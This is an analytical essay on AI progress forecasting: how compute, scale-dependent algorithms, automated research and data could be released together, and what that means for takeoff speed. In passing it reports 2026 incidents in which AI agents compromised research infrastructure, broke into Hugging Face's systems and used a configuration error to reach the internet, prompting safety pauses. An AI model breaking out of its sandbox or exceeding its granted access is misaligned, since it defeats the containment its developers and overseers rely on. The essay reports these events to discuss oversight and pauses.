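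Developers may also restrict agents for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it placed further restrictions on work with Astra. During the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models made up about 85% of the loss. Restrictions on one model may therefore slow overall research only slightly. Oversight could impose a broader limit. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether people can trust their methods of monitoring AI systems.

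The remaining inputs could still be released gradually, with agents taking over slightly longer tasks every month. The release would be more sudden if a new model became reliable enough for people to stop checking most of its work, because the hours they spend on supervision would be freed all at once. A sharp fall in how often researchers intervene in long tasks would be an early sign, and developers could see it months before the resulting models raised the public index.

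## How one release can speed, delay or wait for another

Within months, a developer's agents might find a better way to train models, but the discovery could be of little use until the developer has many more chips. The agents might also use up the chips needed to test it properly. So the timing of one release can depend on another, and two releases together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

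### Algorithms that need scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

They began with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older one. They then measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss, the usual measure of error in predicting text. The best way of normalizing the network's internal signals was 1.87 times as efficient as the worst. A modern optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of marking word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Learning-rate schedules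 made almost no difference. Together, these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and adding estimates for inventions the researchers hadn't tested still left the total under 100.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared how fast each improved with scale. About 1.9 points of the loss are unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to bring the avoidable part down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computation. The factors of 6.3 and 26 given earlier appear to come from a previous version of these experiments.

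A Transformer with four older components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so updating those components was worth about the same at every size. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the value of Chinchilla scaling, the corrected balance between model size and data, grows with scale in large runs.

They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. The total gain was a factor of 3,360, the product of 352 from the Transformer, 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 from everything else. The first two, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. Reaching 22,000 would take another factor of 6.5, and better data may supply some of that.

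The estimate's weakness is that the models were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and would have needed roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 60,000. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the progress in every variation the researchers tried, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

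The gains from other methods may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. The gain rose with scale in both studies. According to the essay, reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, but there is no conclusive evidence of this. Filtering training text may work the other way. According to another study cited in the essay, filtering helps small runs, but with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. If so, a new data center would make some data filtering less valuable.

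### When better algorithms have to wait

The usual formula for capability, *C* = *A* × *T*, multiplies algorithmic quality *A* by training compute *T*. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to use them. Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 10:

| Change | *A* | *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* | *A* × *T* |
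|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms ten times better | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ten times the computation | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both formulas end with a hundredfold gain, but they differ in timing. In the extreme model, tenfold better algorithms alone change nothing. If the chips arrive later, capability rises a hundredfold in one step, and an observer who had tracked only capability would have had no warning. If the chips come first, capability rises in two tenfold steps.

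Real methods fall somewhere in between. The Transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparison, but by a smaller margin. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because they kept getting more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Automated researchers could then still make progress without a new data center, though it would be a different kind of progress.

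Scale also affects whether developers notice a good method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that matters greatly at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small trial. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the Transformer. With today's computing power, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. A large new data center can therefore help developers find a method as well as benefit from it, which would bring the two releases close together.

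### Gains that overlap

Software improvements often yield less together than their separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from their ablations and from the switch to the Transformer, and got a 21.7-fold gain. The measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold, the same as in the easier LSTM comparison above. For the four newer Transformer components, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the combined gain was 1.33 when estimated from fitted curves and 2.7 when estimated from individual training runs, so the size of that shortfall depends on the method.

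Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who used this test to judge the value of modern engines would overestimate it, and would do the same for every other part tested this way.

On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the prediction. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment on data and training recipes showed a similar shortfall. If a new architecture and new training data each gave a threefold gain alone, and overlapped as much as the changes in Gundlach's test, together they would give a gain of about 4.4 times instead of 9. This estimate is rough because both experiments used very small models and neither included continual learning.

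### Competition for chips and staff

Final training runs, research trials, reinforcement learning and AI agents all use the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started very small, but growth like that cannot continue for long without taking chips from other work. Models of automated research often simplify how chips are divided among all these uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, counts only the chips that run automated researchers and leaves the wider division to later work.

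How much this competition matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and labor *L* into a single measure of effort. If the two count equally at the start, the formula is

effort = (½*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

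The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose agents multiply research labor tenfold while experiment compute stays the same. Research effort grows 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, in which case no amount of extra labor can double it. As σ approaches zero, so does the gain from extra labor.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the developers bought far more of it per employee. Read directly, these data give a σ of 2.58, which means labor can replace compute quite easily. But larger models also call for larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on how many trials near the size of the latest models a developer could afford. The price of each such trial had risen faster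 than wages, and this version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that research stalls without more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of these two results is right, with only 27 observations and staff figures that include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs.

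Recent events make a value near zero hard to believe. If labor were useless without more experiments, AI agents could hardly have caused most of the doubling in pace that METR thinks probable at Anthropic. A value well below one is still possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch AI noted that inputs in other industries are often hard to substitute and that AI research may be similar. The value may also change over time. Whitfill wrote in a forum discussion that if it falls, research could speed up for a while and then fizzle.

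Developers could learn more by giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Even with plenty of chips, more agent time may add little progress. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to make a small language model train faster. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. People would therefore still have to supply the harder ideas. Leading laboratories' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, but they also have to check new environments, oversee agents and run the largest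 training jobs.

### Money and pauses as common causes

Two inputs can be released together because of a common cause, without either release affecting the other. The most obvious common cause is money, which developers use to buy chips, hire researchers and order training environments. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories still depend largely on outside investment, so a change in investors' expectations could affect every input before growing revenue had any effect. Other obstacles affect fewer inputs. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures they cite from The Economist, but it didn't prevent improvements to algorithms.

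A safety pause can delay several inputs at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security experiment. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause in any development over safety concerns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run.

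The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out of its closed systems, and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models both resumed on 1 October. One decision had held back two of the four inputs, reinforcement learning and the models that OpenAI's researchers rely on as agents.

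Construction seems to have continued. The technology site tbreak reported that the August pause did not affect OpenAI's planned computing site in Abu Dhabi. The data center in Abilene also seems to have stayed on schedule.

### When lifting a pause would produce a jump

The 11-day pause in September was far too short to produce a visible jump. Computing capacity that grows 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year rises by 3% to 4% in that time. The ECI frontier normally gains about 0.4 points over the same period, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

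After a year's pause, a developer would have 2.6 to 3.3 times as many chips as before if construction continued at the same rate, and its first full-size run could improve capabilities very quickly. Most of this improvement would be catching up, so capabilities would not necessarily pass the level they would have reached without the pause.

The jump would also be smaller if the developer had used its chips for other models, as OpenAI largely did during its August restrictions, because some of the results would already have reached the public by the time the pause ended. New safeguards can also outlast a pause, so some of the unused capacity would go to oversight. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security.

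What the pause forbids matters as much as how long it lasts. If it limited training runs but not research, researchers could accumulate methods that need scale, as in the extreme model. They might accumulate fairly few, though, because they could not test such methods properly under the limit. Forethought argues that, for this reason, a cap on training compute would be more effective than forecasts based on past algorithmic progress suggest.

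A ban on algorithm research while training runs kept growing would have the opposite effect, making undiscovered methods more valuable and easier to find. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so a method whose advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did would be worth about 1.8 times as much after a year's delay. Forethought therefore doubts that such methods could stay undiscovered for long.

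A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. A jump would be most likely after a long pause that covered all the leading developers, let construction proceed, and ended everywhere on the same day. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. If those tools also let developers resume gradually, they would make a joint release less likely.

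### Different delays

Suppose agents discover in January 2027 that a new architecture works far better in very large runs. A developer willing to stop some other research could, within weeks, move two to three times as many of its chips into a nine-month run and finish it by the autumn. If the method instead needs a site that nobody has started to build, construction could take until late 2028, and the model would not be ready until the summer of 2029. In that case, the discovery would cause a second release, but well outside the twelve-month window.

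The delay is much shorter in the other direction. Builders have already started on the large sites due in late 2027 and will finish them whether or not anyone finds a new algorithm. Once those sites open, developers can run larger experiments within weeks and use any promising method in their next models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names months-long training runs and the number of experiments the hardware can run as the two main obstacles to a rapid acceleration on fixed hardware. It considers it plausible that developers could work around both. For example, a developer can add some improvements to a finished model, as the researchers behind Hope did with Llama.

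Each row of the following table reads from left to right. "Needs first" means that the input on the left can't have its full effect until the one on the right is available.

| Input | Link | Other input | Reason and likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers | speeds | Synthetic data and environments | More chips to generate and grade attempts; weeks |
| New data centers | speeds | Automated AI research | More agents and larger experiments; weeks to months |
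| Scale-dependent architectures | needs first | New data centers, or chips from other work | The advantage appears in large runs; up to nine months of training |
| Continual learning added to finished models | no clear link | New data centers | Conversion may take little computation |
| Synthetic data and environments | speeds | Automated AI research | Better graders can teach research skills; months |
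| Synthetic data and environments | no clear link | Continual learning | More training before release doesn't prevent later forgetting |
| Continual learning | speeds | Automated AI research | Experience may improve research judgment, but nobody has shown this yet |
| Automated AI research | speeds | Synthetic data and environments | Agents can write tasks and search for loopholes; weeks |
| Automated AI research | speeds | New architectures | Agents can run more trials while chips and easy ideas last; months |
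| Automated AI research | delays | New architectures | Agents may take chips from experiments; immediate |
| One very large training run | delays | Automated AI research and new architectures | Fewer chips for other research; up to nine months |
| Any of the three software inputs | no clear link within a year | New data centers | A new site usually takes more than a year to build |

The three software inputs can speed one another up within months, but none of them can produce a large new data center within a year. If several releases coincide in 2027 or 2028, the data centers involved will probably be ones that developers had already planned, and their opening dates will be the easiest part of the timing to predict.

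## Whether forecasters treat the releases as correlated

The inputs affect one another, so a forecaster who combines separate estimates of each one can badly misjudge the chance of a joint release. Some published forecasts include several of these links, and others almost none.

### Three meanings of correlation

People can mean three things when they call releases correlated. One release may cause another, as when more chips let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. A forecaster's estimates may be wrong in the same direction for the same reason. For instance, if human-level AI turns out to be easier to build than expected, developers will need less computing power and less research. Or two releases may fall within the same twelve months, which often happens by chance.

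An example with invented figures shows how much shared uncertainty can matter. Suppose each of the four releases has a 30% chance of happening in a given year, and none affects the others. Now suppose instead that the forecaster doesn't know whether the world is fast or slow. In a fast world each release has a 50% chance, in a slow world it has a 10% chance, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each release still has a 30% chance overall, but the chances of combinations change:

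| Releases in the year | Independent | Fast or slow world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 35.9% |
| At least two | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| At least three | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| All four | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The expected number of releases is 1.2 in both columns. Shared uncertainty makes a year with all four releases almost four times as likely, and a year with none more likely too. The chance of at least two hardly changes.

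In this example, one release is also evidence about the others, even though it doesn't cause them. Once a release has happened, the chance that the world is fast rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance of any other given release rises from 30% to 43%. But deliberately delaying one release would not delay the others, as it would if that release caused them. A policymaker therefore needs to know whether the correlation in a forecast comes from a shared cause or from one release causing another.

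### Forecasts in which one input drives another

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy contains many links of this kind. In its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, spending pays for research on algorithms and chips and for larger training runs. Better AI then does more of the research and more of the work in the wider economy, which raises output and leads to more spending.

These links have a large effect on the results. Davidson's simplest calculation, described earlier, gave a takeoff of eight years. When he modeled human investment more carefully and included more bottlenecks, it lengthened to about twelve. When he let AI automate part of the work, it fell to about five. But the model leaves out data, environments and new architectures, so it can't show whether automated research would release them.

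Whitfill, Snodin and Becker concentrate on a single link, from computing power to algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *Y* is METR's time horizon, *A* is the quality of algorithms, *C* is training compute and *E* is experiment compute. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. A higher λ means experiments help more, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Eventually, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

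If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at the 3.5-fold rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows 14-fold. If growth in computing power slows to twofold, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress slows to about 1.9-fold and effective compute grows only 3.7-fold. A forecaster who assumed algorithms would still improve 3.5-fold would expect 7-fold growth.

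Whitfill and colleagues applied this reasoning to OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. If past trends continued, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon grew with training compute at a similar rate in both, although the growth leveled off somewhat in the largest models. This supports the first equation but doesn't test whether more experiments lead to better algorithms, the link that matters most here.

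Whitfill and colleagues' main model also assumes that a shortage of researchers never holds back progress, so adding automated researchers has no effect. This rules out a software-only singularity, which is self-sustaining acceleration without more chips. In an appendix, they add human labor to the model. The main result stays the same if labor growth slows along with growth in computing power, which they find plausible because the two have common causes.

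Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, gives labor a much larger role. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the rate of algorithmic progress depends about equally on labor and experiment compute:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

This is the earlier formula for research effort with σ equal to 1. Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which she takes to mean that algorithms are improving about two to three times as fast as before. With no extra growth in experiment compute, labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten. She considers this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's employees report.

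The formulas differ on which inputs could be released together. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, new data centers lead to better algorithms, and automated research adds nothing. In Cotra's, agents can speed up algorithmic progress on their own, and a new data center would make them more useful.

### Multiplying separate growth rates

A simpler method is to measure how fast each input has grown and multiply the rates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. In their figures, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold.

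The product is correct even if the inputs drive one another, provided all three keep growing at their old rates, but it may be wrong if one of those rates changes. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. Their calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of investment.

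Whitfill and colleagues' rule would give a lower figure. Without growing investment, computing power would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. Algorithmic progress would then slow from 3-fold to about 1.4-fold, for a combined gain of 2.1-fold. The comparison is loose because their rule is about training models and the DeepMind calculation is about running them, but it shows how much a forecast can change if it omits the link between computing power and algorithmic progress. The same link would make the effect of releasing computing power larger than simple multiplication suggests.

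Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty about each rate compounds when the rates are multiplied. How much it compounds depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the three rates could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined rate could plausibly range from 5 to 20. If all three rates are too high or too low together, the range widens to about 3 to 34.

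The report also describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger scale, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. Developers might follow several at once. However, the tenfold rate comes entirely from past trends, so it doesn't depend on how likely these routes are to coincide.

### Estimates that are wrong together

To represent his uncertainty, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the simulation many times with each parameter's value drawn at random from a range. The Open Philanthropy report correlates the draws for at least two of the most important parameters. One is the effective compute needed to train AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that could readily do almost every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The other is the gap between AGI and AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks.

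The gap can't be larger than the remaining distance to AGI. If AGI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and today's AI is still below the 20% mark, the gap must be less than a factor of 100. Removing impossible combinations lowers the median gap from four orders of magnitude to about 3.3 and the median takeoff from five years to about four. Adjusting for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than most other work lowers the median takeoff further, to about three years.

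If AGI needs little computation, the average speed of takeoff is also higher. The largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so developers could quickly enlarge it by taking a bigger share. This one fact would therefore both shorten the distance and raise the speed, much as in the fast world of the invented example.

Davidson's probabilities show how strong this effect is. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. This estimate uses a median requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10<sup>31</sup>, it rises to about 40%.

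The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, contain a different kind of dependence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and in human labor to slow, not counting any help from AI. According to a reply in a discussion on the project's site, both grow more slowly in the later years of the model. If AI misses a milestone in the next few years, further progress toward it depends on two inputs that are growing more slowly. This gives the forecast a long tail of late dates and concentrates the chance of a joint release in the early years.

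### Whether the releases fall in the same year

Davidson's fastest simulations amount to a joint release. About a tenth of all his simulations have takeoffs shorter than ten months, compared with a median of 2.9 years. According to the Open Philanthropy report, takeoffs shorter than a year happen mostly when the gap is small and developers can greatly increase the share of chips in the largest run, and partly because AI may already have automated much of AI research by the start of takeoff. These things coincide in some simulations because of the links and random draws, not because Davidson assumes they do.

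The model is less reliable about whether the releases would coincide within twelve months, because it leaves out several delays in training and deploying AI. Davidson adjusted his personal estimates partly for this reason. His median takeoff is three years, similar to the simulations, but he gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than 20 years. In the simulations, the slowest 10% of takeoffs last more than about 12 years.

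Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the delay between getting new chips and releasing a model trained on them. They calculate that algorithmic progress would take months to adjust to a change in computing power. With the growth rates used above, a one-time doubling of computing power above its trend would eventually make algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and much of that gain could come within a year. An observer would see two releases, one of computing power and one of better algorithms, although only one obstacle had been removed.

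### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined forecasts of coding automation and superintelligence in a single model. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

The group has since moved its dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group shortened its timelines again, slightly.

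The November revision was much larger, and its main cause was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from the report that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

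All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

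Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
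| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of the methods use evidence from Anthropic, and several use the same METR estimate or the same employees' reports. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or its index is misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

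The methods also differ in how they treat links between inputs. The first and third extend a trend and leave out the further speed-up from automation. The AI Futures Model includes that speed-up, which is one reason its date is earlier. The other is that, in most simulations that match METR's estimate, AI already had better research judgment in September 2026, typically equal to a median human researcher's.

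### What filtering does to the uncertain parameters

Lifland and colleagues matched the model to METR's estimate by keeping only the simulations that reached the estimated speed-up, without changing the model's parameter distributions. This filtering can make parameters dependent even if they started out independent. Suppose two parameters, the agents' research judgment and the ease of replacing experiments with labor, are each equally likely to be high or low. If both are high, the simulated speed-up is too large, and if both are low, it is too small. Filtering leaves only the simulations with one high and one low value, so knowing either value reveals the other.

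The real filter is less strict than this. Because a 1.7-fold speed-up was so unexpected, the remaining simulations probably have unusually favorable values for several parameters. But the example shows why a forecaster shouldn't raise every parameter by the full amount in response to the speed-up. Very good research judgment and very easy substitution are partly competing explanations for it.

When Lifland and colleagues added a second filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved considerably later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most simulations that passed the first filter.

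Fewer than 4% of even the most aggressive simulations had predicted such a speed-up, so the filtered forecast depends on the model's rarest cases. The model's structure could be wrong as well as its parameters, in which case filtering would select simulations that matched for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of error but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and said the modeling might contain mistakes, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

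### Disputes about the November forecasts

The step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI depends on another assumption about correlation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI will also need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR's report provides no evidence on this. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

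The disagreement is about whether automated research would also release the data input. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If one thinks there is then a 70% chance that TED-AI follows before the end of the year, the overall probability is 49%, near the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range. If the other puts the second step at 30% because the data would take longer, the overall probability is 21%. The first forecaster therefore considers TED-AI in 2027 more than twice as likely as the second does, although they agree about automated research.

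Tadepalli also thinks that growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's speed-up. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use separate computing time. In Cotra's formula, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires labor to become nine times as productive if experiment compute stays on its trend, but only 2.25 times as productive if experiment compute is four times its trend. If experiment compute did contribute, a forecaster who attributed the whole speed-up to agents would expect too much from further automation, and might mistake a release of computing power for one of automated research.

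Ramez Naam doubted in September that an intelligence explosion was under way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend had predicted.

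If Naam is right, the same measurement error has affected many forecasts, because they depend on benchmark scores. His criticism applies less directly to METR's study of Anthropic, which drew on internal evidence. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published as much detail as OpenAI.

The November revisions also don't represent everyone who worries about AI risk. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in this community, most people think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. However, some observers who had been more skeptical have partly changed their minds.

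### What surveys have asked

Asking people directly could avoid some of these modeling problems, but surveys have mostly covered the overall result. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 8%.

This question covers computing power and algorithms together, so a joint release would help bring about the event. In the earlier example of twelvefold annual growth, tripling the pace means 1,728-fold growth a year. If chips kept growing fourfold, algorithmic progress would have to become about 5.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If chip growth doubled in speed, to 16-fold a year, algorithms would still have to progress about 4.3 times as fast. The answers don't show which of these combinations, if any,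 the participants had in mind.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about a different event, the arrival of AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. In another 2026 report, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

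These dates are about 20 years later than the November forecasts. Differences in definitions and timing may explain part of the gap. Participants may also disagree about how closely the inputs are linked, but a single date isn't enough to show this. Someone who expects a slow series of separate releases and someone who expects a long wait followed by a joint release could both answer 2050.

No published survey seems to have asked for the probability that two or more of the four inputs will be released within the same year. Answers to separate questions about each input would not be enough to calculate it. If people gave each release a 30% chance, the chance of all four could be anything from zero to 30%, depending on how the releases were related.

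Averaging the answers can hide the relationship too. Suppose every participant treats the four releases as independent, but half the panel gives each release a 50% chance and the other half gives each a 10% chance. The average for each release is 30%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 0.8% chance of all four. Calculating each participant's joint probability first and then averaging gives 3.1%. These figures match the example of fast and slow worlds because disagreement about the general pace of AI has the same effect as shared uncertainty.

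A better survey would define a measurable sign of each release and ask each participant for the chance of seeing at least two, at least three, or all four in a named year. It would then ask how those chances would change if one release had already happened, and if a government had deliberately prevented it. A participant who thinks the releases only share a cause would revise the chances in the first case but not in the second.

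## What a joint release would do to takeoff speed

A joint release could shorten takeoff by causing a one-time jump in effective compute, or by strengthening the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

### A jump without feedback

Suppose computing power, algorithms and data reach 3, 5 and 2 times their trend levels. These figures are invented. If the gains multiply, effective compute is 30 times its trend level. With normal growth of twelvefold a year, that equals about 1.4 years of progress (log 30 / log 12 = 1.37), or about 22 points on the ECI.

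If the gains arrive over three months, the developer also makes 0.25 years of ordinary progress in that time. The total is 0.25 + 1.37 = 1.62 years of progress, about 6.5 times the usual pace. If the gains overlap, as separate improvements often do, the combined gain might be 10x instead of 30x, which is equivalent to about 0.9 years of progress.

| Time over which the gains arrive | Pace with a 30-fold gain | Pace with a 10-fold gain |
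|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6.5× | 4.7× |
| One year | 2.4× | 1.9× |
| Two years | 1.7× | 1.5× |

Someone with only one year of data could easily mistake such a jump for a lasting change. A pace of 1.9 to 2.4 times the old one is close to METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic.

By Davidson's definition of takeoff, such a jump shortens takeoff only if it comes after AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. At twelvefold growth a year, the four orders of magnitude in his simplest calculation take 3.7 years. A 30-fold jump during that time cuts this to 2.3 years.

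### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A jump has a more lasting effect if better AI also speeds up research. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *I* the amount it increases each year, so efficiency grows at a rate of *I*/*A*. When *A* rises by 1%, the growth rate rises only if *I* rises by more than 1%.

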